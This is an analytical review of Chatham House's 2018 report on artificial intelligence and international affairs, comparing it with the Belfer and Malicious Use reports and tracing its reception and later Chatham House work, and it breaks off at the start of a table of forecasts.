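# Chatham House's 2018 report on artificial intelligence and international affairs: reception, legacy and forecasts

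## What the 2018 report argued and who wrote it

In June 2018 the London policy institute Chatham House published *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs: Disruption Anticipated*, by Cummings, Roff and colleagues. The report considers how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect international politics over the following 10 to 15 years. Its five authors divided the subject between them and did not always agree.

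Smart Thinking's directory entry *Chatham House* dates the institute, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, to 1920. Chatham House's *Annual review 2024/25* (2025) gives its mission as helping governments and societies build a secure, prosperous and just world. The institute takes no positions of its own, and a notice in the 2018 report makes the authors responsible for the opinions in it. "Chatham House predicted" is therefore a loose way to talk about the report, since each claim belongs to whoever wrote the chapter.

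Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote the chapter on warfare. Heather Roff, an Oxford researcher on the ethics of military technology, wrote about human security, the safety and basic needs of people rather than states. Kenneth Cukier, a senior editor at *The Economist*, wrote about the economy. Jacob Parakilas, deputy head of Chatham House's US and the Americas Programme, wrote the introduction and the conclusions with Hannah Bryce.

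The report is therefore only partly Bryce's work. Her name comes last of the five on the cover, and the two chapters she shares with Parakilas fill ten of the 46 pages of chapters. These chapters matter more than their length suggests because they contain the report's general framework and its policy recommendations. Her author note describes her as "formerly" assistant head of the International Security Department, so she had left the post by the time the report came out, though the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Hannah Bryce*, still gives the job in the present tense. The note lists her research areas as human security (particularly explosive weapons), women in the military, cybersecurity policy and the humanitarian sector.

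Chatham House published the full report on 14 June 2018, more than a year after the first target date. It had released the warfare chapter as a research paper in January 2017, and Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, introduced it as a draft for a report due that spring. Cummings moved the date to the autumn in a revised copy, and Roff (2017) gave the same date in *Advancing Human Security through Artificial Intelligence*, her chapter, which appeared in May.

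The authors updated the text in places. Cummings, for example, added the case of a pedestrian killed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 by a self-driving car that failed to detect her. But much of the technical evidence had not changed since early 2017, and some was older.

Chatham House funded the project through its Director's Research and Innovation Fund, and outside reviewers read some or all of the text. The authors also thanked sponsors of their wider research, which included the US Army, the US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research for Cummings, and Google DeepMind for Roff.

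### Three roles for AI

In the introduction, Parakilas and Bryce set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs comparably to the human brain across all tasks. They thought it would take "decades, or perhaps centuries" to develop. They also assumed that people would keep making the top-level decisions. They sorted the narrower jobs that officials might soon hand to machines into three roles.

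In an analytical role, AI sorts information. The report's main example is a network of sensors that checks whether states are obeying a nuclear, chemical or biological arms treaty. Monitoring the sensors' output is dull but requires trained specialists. A machine-learning system would not tire of it. The system would raise many false alarms at first, but its accuracy would improve as specialists corrected them.

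A predictive role means forecasting events. A government might use machine learning to predict the other side's position and tactics in a negotiation. Parakilas and Bryce wrote that predictive algorithms were not yet reliably better than people, and that a negotiation is harder to forecast than most things because the other side is also trying to win, perhaps with algorithms of its own.

The operational role covers machines that act in the physical world, such as autonomous vehicles and autonomous weapons (weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control). Parakilas and Bryce expected the vehicles to affect world politics mainly by displacing jobs. They argued that an autonomous strike aircraft can fly longer and is more expendable than a piloted one, but is less flexible, and that this does not by itself shift the balance of power. They thought cyberweapons that learn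 and act on their own might be an exception.

The executive summary, which has no byline, attaches an effect and a rough timing to each role:

| Role | Example | Expected effect | Expected timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analytical | Monitoring treaty sensors | Limited: officials see the world somewhat differently | Partly under way in 2018 |
| Predictive | Forecasting a negotiating position | Sharper: a power gap between those with trusted systems and those without | Later than analytical uses |
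| Operational | Autonomous vehicles and weapons | Potentially radical, in how people make decisions and carry them out | Unlikely to arrive fully in the near term |

For all three, Parakilas and Bryce expected people and machines to work in teams, which they called "centaurs". The machine processes the data, and the human checks the results and remains responsible for them. They saw the danger in the handover between the two. Their example was a crash in May 2016, when a Tesla drove at full speed into the side of a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's sensors could not tell the white trailer from the sky, and the driver was not supervising the car properly.

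### Cummings on warfare

Cummings ranked four kinds of reasoning to assess which military tasks a machine could take over. She adapted the ranking from a 1983 taxonomy by J. Rasmussen, adding expertise as the highest level and the idea that uncertainty increases with each level.

- Skills are fast, practised reactions, such as a pilot reading the gauges and adjusting the controls. A computer can do this with a feedback loop that compares where the aircraft is with where it should be.
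- Rules are stored procedures. When a fire light comes on, the pilot steadies the aircraft and then turns to the manual. Much of this fits an if–then–else program.
- Knowledge comes in when no procedure fits. Cummings's example is the airliner that lost both engines over New York in 2009. The captain had to picture how each option would play out, and chose to land on the Hudson River.
- Expertise adds judgment and intuition under time pressure, as in a decision to release a weapon.

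Computers do best at the lower levels and people at the upper ones because, Cummings argued, it is often unclear which rules apply in an uncertain situation. Humans cope through induction, forming general rules from particular cases. Algorithms are "brittle" because they can only weigh variables that their designers identified in advance, and they may miss an event even slightly different from those in their data. Even so, she thought that humans, like computers, were guessing from incomplete information.

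The uncertainty of the setting matters as much as the type of task. Finding a route is rule-based for both drones and cars, but a drone has good sensors and flies through a mostly empty sky, while a car has poorer sensors and drives on crowded streets. The same reasoning applies to targets. A missile can already hit a fixed point on a military base, but Cummings judged that a drone could not yet confirm that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. She put that capacity "several years away".

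The ladder is clear and useful, but her evidence for its upper half was thin by 2018. She cited a 1997 paper for the claim about brittleness. Her figures on image recognition (15.8 per cent accuracy across some 22,000 object categories, and 60 to 70 per cent across 1,000) came from papers published in 2012 and 2014. She was therefore judging deep learning largely on its first results, since Cukier, two chapters later, dates its founding papers to 2012.

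The rest of her chapter, on money and people, is better supported. Aerospace and defence firms spent only about 15 per cent as much on research and development as the information and communication sector did worldwide. Engineers went where the money was, as when Uber hired 40 roboticists from a single centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015. Cummings also blamed military culture. The US Navy had developed the X-47 as an autonomous fighter-bomber but, despite successful sea trials, planned to turn it into a refuelling tanker. She feared that armed forces would end up leasing AI from companies like Google and Amazon, or fielding weapons that nobody had the expertise to test properly.

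### Roff on human security

Roff was more hopeful. She named three constraints on protecting people from disasters and violence: not knowing about a threat in advance, not being able to plan a response, and lacking the capacity to respond. She thought AI could overcome all three "in the coming years".

On knowing, she distinguished data from knowledge. Billions of devices produce facts that mean nothing until somebody puts them in context, and software that finds patterns can help. Her main example was EMBERS, a system that forecast events such as unrest from tweets, news, satellite images and restaurant bookings. Citing the project's own web page, she reported that it was 94 per cent accurate up to eight days ahead. That figure doesn't show, for example, how many events the system missed.

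Roff pointed out that the UN needs six to 12 months to plan and field a peacekeeping mission. Algorithms can already choose supply bases, routes and schedules in an emergency, and she believed they could automate most of the work of the UN department that supports field missions. But she traced the delay to the UN's procedures and zero-growth budget, which limits how much automation would help, since a mission would still need a Security Council resolution. She noted, however, that the UN does its detailed planning only after the political approvals, even though it often has enough information to draft contingency plans sooner.

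Roff had doubts about using AI to respond, because the aim is to empower people and AI can do the opposite. US courts had considered risk scores from an algorithm that wrongly rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend. Aid agencies were collecting refugees' fingerprints to prevent fraud, but a hostile government could use the records to persecute them. She therefore wanted humanitarian AI to be open source, with strong protection for personal data, and suggested testing each application by whether it most helps the people who have least.

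### Cukier on the economy

Cukier expected AI to create a great deal of wealth but saw no reason why the wealth would spread evenly. He called AI a general-purpose technology, one that changes every industry it reaches, and thought its effects might match those of electrification or computing. In US car factories, a robot welder cost about $8 an hour to run, while a human welder cost $25. He thought the larger gains would come from work that no team of people could do. Otto, a German online retailer, used an algorithm with about 200 variables to predict purchases a month ahead, and was buying 200,000 products a month without human involvement.

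He had several reasons to expect uneven gains. Between 2001 and 2007, labour productivity grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year in the most productive 5 per cent of firms, and by about 1 per cent in the rest. Those years came before deep learning, so the figures are evidence about information technology in general. He worried more about wages than about mass unemployment. He preferred an OECD estimate that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable to the well-known Oxford figure of 47 per cent for the US, because the OECD looked at tasks within jobs rather than whole occupations. But people who compete with cheap machines may keep their jobs only by accepting less pay. He noted that workers in Britain's industrial revolution waited some 60 years for substantial real wage gains.

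Robots could also hurt poor countries by bringing the manufacture of cheap goods back to rich countries. Poor countries have usually got richer by exporting such goods first and then moving up to more valuable ones. Cukier nonetheless concluded that the economic balance between nations would probably stay much as it was, provided countries adopted AI at a similar pace, as they had with mobile phones. The comparison is weak because a farmer can benefit from a phone made elsewhere, while Cukier himself argued that owning the robots is what matters with AI.

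### Where the authors pull apart

The difference in tone is clearest between the executive summary and Cukier's chapter. The summary describes AI in 2018 as "somewhat mundane", with "relatively minor advancements" in particular areas, while Cukier wrote that "something extraordinary happened" over the previous decade. Both can be right up to a point, since a technology can be modest at first and important later, as electricity was. But the summary expects AI to stay mundane "very likely for the foreseeable future", which is hard to reconcile with Cukier's suggestion that it could be a second electrification. The summary's paragraph on Cukier omits that comparison.

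The contributors also disagreed on substance. Parakilas and Bryce doubted that algorithms forecast better than people, while Roff held that EMBERS far outperformed political scientists. Cummings thought a ban on autonomous weapons might be impractical, because a missile's guidance system will resemble a delivery drone's. In the conclusions, Bryce and Parakilas acknowledged her point but still thought that moving towards a ban "could be a useful strategy". Cukier dismissed the investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that other countries would become economic dependants of the US or China as "overly cynical", but the report's first recommendation warns against that kind of dependence.

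### Recommendations and omissions

There are six recommendations, which Bryce and Parakilas set out in the final chapter:

- Governments should develop and keep their own AI talent, so that expertise does not stay concentrated in the US and China or in narrow sections of society.
- Companies, governments and foundations should fund humanitarian AI, which is unlikely to turn a profit soon.
- People outside the technical professions should learn what AI can and cannot do.
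- Public and private developers should work closely together, particularly in defence.
- Engineers and policymakers should jointly write clear codes of practice, taking what lessons they can from arms control and trade rules.
- Developers and regulators should design the interfaces between humans and machines with care, and keep reviewing them.

None of the six recommendations has a budget, a deadline or a named institution to carry it out, so they are easy to agree with but hard to check. Chatham House also published a short version the same day, *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs* (2018). It names only Cummings and Roff at the top, although Bryce and Parakilas wrote the recommendations chapter. All five authors are credited at the end.

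The authors said they were not trying to forecast particular technologies, but they made many statements about timing that can be checked against later events. They acknowledged that the report has no chapters on medicine, public health or law, although Roff mentions cancer diagnosis and Cukier uses lawyers to show how a job breaks down into tasks. They also acknowledged leaving out AI in disinformation and elections. Public attention had turned to that subject as they were finishing, and they promised to take it up in later work.

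## How it compares with the Belfer and Malicious Use reports

Two other reports on AI and security came out while Chatham House was still finishing its own. Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, in July 2017. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) followed seven months later and examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. Both covered narrower questions than the Chatham House report and assumed faster progress.

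| | Allen and Chan | Brundage and colleagues | Cummings and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How will AI change US national security? | How can people forecast, prevent and limit malicious uses of AI? | How might AI affect international politics? |
| Method | Comparison with four earlier technologies | Expert workshop, then further research | Separate chapters by specialists |
| Time horizon | Near and long term | Five years | 10 to 15 years |
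| Assumed pace | Fast | Fast overall, but uneven between tasks | Mostly gradual |
| Main audience | US government | Policymakers and AI researchers | Governments and international NGOs |

### The Belfer report

Allen and Chan did their study for the director of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. They argued that AI would affect military power, control of information and economic strength. AI had progressed much faster than expected over the previous five years, and they thought it would matter at least as much to national security as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had.

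Allen and Chan based their policy advice on how the US government had managed those four technologies. For each one, they considered its destructive power, its cost, how hard it was to build, how much its civilian and military uses overlapped, and how hard it was to monitor. These features largely determine which controls can work. A nuclear weapon needs rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for. Software is easy to copy and mostly civilian, so controls designed for nuclear weapons would work poorly for it. One lesson they drew was that a government has to both promote and restrain commercial activity.

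All four technologies in the comparison transformed American defence, so their history may help if AI turns out to be transformative, but it can't show that AI will be.

The recommendations have three aims: keeping the US ahead, supporting peaceful and commercial uses, and reducing the risk of catastrophe. Allen and Chan often named the agency that should act. For example, they wanted the Defense Department to run war games about AI, and the National Security Council and the Defense and State Departments to study which uses of AI the US should try to restrict by treaty. It is much easier to check whether anybody followed this advice than whether anybody followed the six recommendations in the 2018 report.

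### The Malicious Use report

The Malicious Use report followed a two-day workshop that Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired in Oxford in February 2017, with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors acknowledged that they still disagreed about a good deal. The report covers only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It is also limited to deliberate harm and leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and arms races.

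Their main argument is about the cost of an attack. In spear phishing, a fraudster researches a target and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than a mass email but takes skilled labour, so an attacker has to choose between deceiving a few people well and reaching many people badly. A system that automates the research and the writing weakens that trade-off. Anyone with more computing power can run more copies of it, and the attacker doesn't even need to speak the target's language. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected AI to expand existing threats, add new ones, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. They divided the threats into three domains:

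- Digital security concerns attacks on computer systems. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had already built a program that wrote tailored tweets to get people to click on a link. But the authors knew of no publicly documented case of a real attacker using AI.
- Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, such as a drone strike or tampering that makes a self-driving car crash.
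- Political security concerns a society's ability to debate truthfully and govern itself. The threats here include automated surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. Deepfakes, videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, began to spread on Reddit while the authors were writing.

The Malicious Use report illustrates these domains with short fictional scenarios, including one in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a German ministry and kills the finance minister. It states that the scenarios are not definitive forecasts, and it gives no probabilities for them. The report is therefore better at explaining how an attack might work than at showing which attacks deserve the most money and attention.

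The Malicious Use report was better informed than the Chatham House report about the state of the technology. It said that the best image-recognition systems had improved from about 70 per cent accuracy to 98 per cent on one benchmark in half a decade, passing the human score of 95 per cent. Four months later, Cummings's chapter in the Chatham House report still gave a figure of 60 to 70 per cent, which looks badly outdated by comparison. Part of the gap is probably due to scoring, since the usual score on this benchmark counts an answer as correct if any of the system's five best guesses is right.

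Brundage and colleagues noted that much of robotics had changed far less than image recognition, and warned against assuming near-term progress on any given task. They also cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought machines would more likely than not outperform people at every task surveyed within 50 years. Parakilas and Bryce's estimate of "decades, or perhaps centuries" allows for that timeline but also for a much longer one.

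The Malicious Use report makes four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on. Both should borrow methods from fields such as computer security, where organisations hire people to attack their own systems to find weak points. They should also bring more kinds of people into the discussion. These recommendations are about as general as those in the Chatham House report. The Malicious Use report describes this as deliberate, because its main aim was to identify areas for further research. The most contentious of these areas was whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings.

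### A commercial drone as a weapon

All three reports cover some version of the same case, in which somebody buys a cheap commercial drone, attaches an explosive and adds software that guides it to a target.

Allen and Chan thought the gains would go to weak states and non-state groups. If companies develop drones that deliver packages over long distances, these groups get a form of long-range precision strike without building it themselves. Brundage and colleagues cited them in making the same point, adding that such attacks had previously required enough money for something like a cruise missile. On this argument, the timing depends more on the delivery industry than on any army. Allen and Chan's general advice to study treaty limits and invest in countering AI systems would apply here, but a treaty between states does little to restrain a group that buys commercial drones.

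The Malicious Use report went into the most detail. It suggested that small groups and lone attackers might gain most, and that some of the danger was already present. Islamic State and Hamas had used drones with human pilots, and anyone could download software for recognising faces, planning routes and coordinating a swarm. Autonomy would let one person launch many drones at once. The report predicted that the gap between attack and defence would grow in the near term because defences are expensive and an attack can happen anywhere, including on crowded streets, which usually lack the radar and nets that an airport can pay for.

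The Malicious Use report then looks for points in the supply chain where a government could step in. DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, had about 70 per cent of the consumer drone market, so safety standards for a few companies could reach most of the drones on sale. Manufacturers could program drones to stay out of certain areas, and shops could restrict sales as they do with guns. The attacker also needs an explosive, which rich countries already control fairly well. None of these measures would stop a determined attacker who builds a drone from parts, but together they would make an attack harder for other attackers.

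In the 2018 report, Cummings was more concerned that armed forces were falling behind the commercial market, and she treated drones as evidence of this. She wrote that terrorists might be able to buy drones online that were at least as capable as the military's, and that footage of armed drones was already easy to find on YouTube. She did not expect small companies to match an aircraft like the US Air Force's Predator, though she thought they would compete in surveillance and communications. She gave no date for the terrorist threat and proposed no measures against it. The report's general recommendations on talent and cooperation with companies would help armed forces catch up, but would not protect people from a drone attack.

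Parakilas and Bryce held that autonomous weapons do not by themselves change the balance of power, but they had in mind strike aircraft, which only states can afford. Their view also looks weaker for cheap drones, which give an air weapon to people who had none.

### How original was the 2018 report?

Cummings's best-supported argument was that AI expertise was moving from the military to commercial companies. Andrew Ilachinski's *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, also held that the key technologies were coming from the commercial world. CNA approved it in January 2017, the month Chatham House published Cummings's paper, so neither is likely to have taken the point from the other. The point was probably already common knowledge among specialists. Cummings made it more concrete with figures on research spending and hiring.

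The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, another European institute, also took up the subject, with funding from the Dutch defence ministry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017) came out in May 2017, the month Roff's chapter first appeared, and considered what AI meant for small and medium-sized armed forces. This choice of audience filled a gap that the other reports left, since Allen and Chan wrote for a superpower and most of Cummings's military examples are American.

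The expectation of gradual change was also familiar. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress from April 2018, reports that a few analysts expected AI to have minimal impact on future combat, while a larger number expected at least an evolutionary effect and perhaps a revolutionary one. Cummings was writing about the technology rather than its effect on combat when she called recent advances in machine learning "evolutionary and not revolutionary", but the phrase puts her at the cautious end of that debate.

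The drone example also has a longer history, as Brundage and colleagues cited articles on drone terrorism from 2015 and 2016. The Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy already included human–machine teams, the "centaurs" of the 2018 report, and Parakilas and Bryce wrote that the US military had tried them.

Some of the overlap comes from people who worked on more than one report. Roff attended the Oxford workshop in February 2017 and is one of the 26 authors listed on the resulting Malicious Use report. Allen is another, though his name is not on the list of workshop participants. By then he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a recorded discussion of the Belfer report, introduces him as a new adjunct fellow. Nobody wrote for all three reports. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, is a looser link.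 He co-wrote the Malicious Use report, and Parakilas and Bryce cited one of his papers to support their claim about the balance of power. Because the three reports are not fully independent, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

The Chatham House report was original mainly in its range. Neither of the other two describes anything like its three roles for AI in diplomacy and policymaking, or treats aid agencies or poor countries as subjects in their own right. A month later, however, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) also listed diplomacy and development, alongside defence and intelligence, as areas where governments could use AI.

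### What each report leaves out

Roff's chapter has no counterpart in the other two reports. She started from the UN's 1994 definition of human security, which has seven parts: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. She acknowledged the complaint that a definition this broad excludes almost nothing. But it let her ask how AI could help people facing hunger or a flood. A report about attackers or American power would probably leave them out.

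The Chatham House report's discussion of the economy is less distinctive, because Allen and Chan covered the subject too. They considered how AI would affect national strength, and suggested that a small country with a lead in AI could become much more powerful than its population would imply. Cukier was more interested in how the gains would be shared. Brundage and colleagues excluded unemployment and other indirect effects, along with harm caused without malice, such as the harm Cummings feared from armies fielding weapons that nobody had tested properly.

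The 2018 report lacks a threat model, meaning an account of who might attack, by what means, and which defences could stop them. It mentions terrorists, hostile governments and autonomous cyberweapons, but never works through an attack from start to finish. As a result, its recommendations don't cover securing AI systems against theft or tampering, or tracing an attacker. Its call for codes of practice could cover these measures but doesn't mention them.

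Roff proposes that humanitarian AI should be open source, but the Malicious Use report, which she co-wrote, raises the possibility that open publication helps attackers. The two positions are compatible for harmless software, such as a program that plans supply routes. They are harder to reconcile for software that forecasts unrest, because a government could use the same forecast to send food or to arrest the organisers. The Chatham House report never discusses how to decide which software is safe to publish.

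The other large gap is disinformation, which the report left for later work. Allen and Chan had warned about AI-enabled forgery in July 2017, and Roff had co-authored a long discussion of faked video and automated propaganda four months before the Chatham House report. The project had an author who knew the subject, and even a short section drawing on that work would have helped.

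## Who took the report up, and what Chatham House did next

The 2018 report left few visible traces outside Chatham House. They are easier to weigh after separating four kinds of uptake:

- A library catalogues the report, or a website reposts it.
- The press reports on it.
- Another author cites it in an argument.
- A government or other organisation changes a policy because of it.

The list runs from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest. A citation is stronger evidence than a library catalogue entry, because a librarian can catalogue a report without reading it, but an author who cites it has at least found something in it to use.

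References to the report are harder to count because Cummings and Roff released their chapters in 2017, and a reference to one of those chapters doesn't show that anybody read the 2018 volume. It also doesn't show how readers received the three roles or the recommendations, which Parakilas and Bryce wrote.

### Traces outside Chatham House

Almost all mentions of the full report are catalogue entries. The Texas A&M University library, Labourline and European Sources Online, a database run from Cardiff University, all list it. The Spanish foreign ministry's library filed it under artificial intelligence, international politics and decision-making, with links for both the ministry's internal network and the public web. Spanish diplomats could find it easily, but the entry doesn't show whether any of them opened it. A Greek website reposted the short summary by Cummings and Roff nearly word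 for word, without comment. A Polish site lists Cummings's 2017 paper under a translated title.

The best press coverage came 16 months before the full report. Ivers (2017), in *Who will have the AI edge?*, summarised Cummings's paper for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about technological threats to humanity. Ivers highlighted the figures on research spending and the scale from simple reactions to expert judgment, and explained that companies were pulling ahead of armed forces in large part because of driverless cars. Ivers wrote that it was "anybody's guess" whether any of this would make Washington take AI more seriously. The piece is a short reading recommendation, and Ivers did not test Cummings's figures or ask another expert about them.

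A web search found no stories from June 2018 about the full report. On publication day, Chatham House promoted it on its own podcast with an interview with Parakilas about machine learning and public–private partnerships on AI regulation. The episode's blurb describes AI as "developing rapidly", a livelier phrase than the executive summary's "somewhat mundane".

The only citation found is also to the 2017 paper. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, cited Cummings on the brittleness of AI systems, using the 2017 version even though it had been a chapter in the 2018 report for nearly five years. Chatham House published Holland Michel's paper too.

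In *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari reviewed research on AI and international relations to introduce a collection of short articles. They cited Allen and Chan's Belfer report on the possibility that a decisive lead in AI-based analysis could make a state's foreign policy more aggressive. They did not cite the 2018 report, although they concluded, much as Cukier did, that AI seems to deepen existing gaps between states more than it overturns the system. The omission may be partly due to how they divided the field. They covered war, law and norms, and strategy but left out political economy, so the chapters by Roff and Cukier fell largely outside their review.

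The Malicious Use report reached at least some business readers. *The Ticker* (summer 2018), a column in the consultancy Insigniam's magazine, Insigniam Quarterly, summarised the report's warning about misuse. One academic review and one magazine column are far too little evidence to rank the three reports by influence.

The search found no policy change that anyone has traced to the 2018 report. The counts below are a minimum, because the search did not cover citation databases or parliamentary, NATO and EU papers, where evidence of influence on policy would be most likely to appear. Officials also use reports without citing them, so the search can't rule out that the report had some influence.

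| Traces found | 2017 papers | 2018 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogue entries and reposts | 1 | 5 |
| Press coverage | 1 | 0 |
| Citations in an argument | 1 | 0 |
| Policy changes | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are tiny, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Cummings's argument had been available since January 2017, so nobody needed the longer volume to read or cite it. Publishing the chapters early probably helped Cummings and drew attention away from the parts that were new in 2018.

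### Parakilas at RAND Europe

An author can also carry a report's ideas into a new job without anyone citing the report. After Chatham House, Parakilas wrote a column on defence technology from Lagos and worked on US–UK defence relations at the US embassy in London, according to *Jacob Parakilas*, a profile by the Estonian think tank ICDS. He then joined RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, to lead research on defence strategy.

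In March 2024 the British defence and foreign ministries commissioned RAND Europe to write a short study of military AI, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024). Parakilas is the third of its 11 authors. They reported "deep uncertainty" about the effects of AI and offered a first list of priorities, which they advised revising as the evidence improved. They thought that whether an issue became a risk or an opportunity would depend on how quickly and effectively states adapted. The study is more cautious than the 2018 executive summary, which gave rough timing for each role.

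The study let one of the 2018 authors advise the British government directly. But the ministries were paying for RAND's expertise, and nothing suggests that they had the 2018 report in mind. They also may not have changed any policy as a result of the study.

Other researchers have started to use the RAND work. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, appears to cite it in passing when explaining why it matters how AI systems reason about military intervention. Chupilkin gave a language model five invented crises based on recent conflicts, varied seven factors such as expected deaths, and collected 64,000 answers on a scale from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Strong domestic support and a high chance of victory each raised the score by more than 20 points, while each of the harms, including civilian deaths, lowered it by about 5 to 10. The experiment concerns a possibility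 that Parakilas and Bryce set aside in 2018, when they assumed that people would keep making such decisions.

### Later AI work at Chatham House

The 2018 report came from Chatham House's International Security Department and its US and the Americas Programme. Three later papers on AI, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, came from the Digital Society Initiative, later renamed the Digital Society Programme. The change of team may explain why so little of the 2018 report carries over into them.

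Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council in New York, wrote the 2023 paper after reviewing national AI strategies, and argued that governments were building policy on four weak assumptions: that AI is intelligent, that more data makes better AI, that countries are in a race, and that engineers can build ethical principles into software. For example, a diagnostic system that learned from one hospital's patients may do worse at another, so a national store of health data could create privacy risks without producing useful AI. Holland Michel organised the paper around these assumptions and did not use the three roles.

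Holland Michel agreed with Cummings about the limits of the technology. The paper disagrees about the economy with Cukier's chapter, which it does not mention. Cukier had compared AI to electrification, and Holland Michel thought this comparison discouraged governments from limiting AI and exposed them to bad investments.

The criticism of the AI race is also relevant to the 2018 report's first recommendation, that governments should develop their own AI talent. Many governments judge their progress by international rankings, and Poland aimed for a top-ten place in one of them. But Stanford's ranking of AI skills relies on what LinkedIn users write about themselves, so a country could climb it without gaining the expertise that Bryce and Parakilas wanted.

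Holland Michel also made the argument in The Independent, a national newspaper, writing that dozens of countries "from China to Chile" had based their policies on the same flawed assumptions. The article reached general readers, but it was the author's own promotion rather than press coverage.

Bryce and Parakilas had advised policymakers to learn from arms control while recognising that AI is different. In June 2023 Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* put much more weight on the difference. It argued against proposals from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Allen and Chan had made a similar point in 2017.

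The next year, *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) collected nine essays on responsible AI. None of the ten contributors had worked on the 2018 report. One of them, Elliot Jones, considered what an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, might work on.

Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, returned to the 2018 report's worry about depending on the US and China. Bego thought that defence spending and the wish for home-grown technology might spread AI development across more countries. Cummings had described armed forces losing talent to richer commercial companies, whereas Bego expected defence money to drive some of the innovation.

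### From codes of practice to crisis planning

The clearest break with the 2018 report is over how countries might agree on rules. Bryce and Parakilas wanted policymakers and engineers to write clear codes of practice together. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argued that better principles would not be enough, because the main players' interests conflict. The US has no incentive to bind its own companies by treaty. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Many other countries want access to the technology more than they want strict rules.

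Governments also have far less money than the companies they would regulate. The UK committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, while an industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Holland Michel had wondered in 2023 whether the AI boom was nearly over, but it continued. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that rapid progress may only be possible after a crisis makes the consequences of inaction too serious.

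Wilkinson and colleagues also listed falling trust and disagreement over basic facts as obstacles. This overlaps with the follow-up work on disinformation that Cummings and colleagues had promised, but Wilkinson and colleagues were writing about governance and did not present their paper as that follow-up. Holland Michel mentioned disinformation only briefly, noting that language models are good at producing false or divisive text. Chatham House may have published the promised work elsewhere.

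A code roughly like the one Bryce and Parakilas wanted now exists, though nothing connects it to their report. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers transparency, safety and security, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow it. Wilkinson and colleagues called it "highly contested and non-binding", and thought it vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. This seems a little harsh, since the code explains how companies can meet obligations under EU law. They argued more convincingly that many countries once expected to copy the EU's approach have turned elsewhere.

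Their case for expecting a crisis to help rests mainly on three examples. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board, partly because central banks and the G20 already existed and could do the work. WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers within a day in 2017, led the UK to centralise its response to cyberattacks but produced very little international governance. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts and led to hardly any lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

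Only the financial crisis, then, produced strong international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues also credited WannaCry with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, but the UN norms they had in mind date from 2015, two years before the attack. Chernobyl, which they discuss more briefly, is a stronger example because the disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. Even in that case, states already had the IAEA as a place to negotiate.

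The examples therefore give more support to Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to prepare than to the idea that a crisis has to come first. They acknowledged that crises guarantee nothing and called their approach "explicitly second-best". They wanted governments to draft treaties in advance, give AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to a crisis, and set up hotlines between rival states. They also wanted companies to build ways to shut their systems down. One of their models is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down certain greenhouse gases. The US had drafted it years before other governments were ready to sign, and Wilkinson and colleagues mention no disaster that changed those governments' minds.

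Preparing for a crisis is compatible with writing codes of practice, since a government could make an existing code binding once the politics allowed it. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published a month earlier, was more hopeful about acting sooner. It recommended small meetings, especially ones led by scientists, where countries could build support for tested solutions and then take them to larger gatherings.

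Wilkinson and colleagues did not cite the 2018 report or use its three roles, and none of them had worked on it. Some of their proposals, such as closer ties between governments and AI companies, resemble its recommendations, but these ideas were common by 2026. A more specific link may be their call for scenario exercises, for which they gave Chatham House's own as an example. Parakilas had led work on the operational concept for the institute's Simulation Centre, according to ICDS, and coordinated seven policy wargames there.

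## Which forecasts have held up by 2026

In the 2018 report, Cummings and colleagues said they were not making specific technical predictions, so some of their remarks about timing are asides rather than forecasts. Their horizon runs to between 2028 and 2033, so whether a claim looks right or wrong in December 2026 may still change.

| Claim | Author | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
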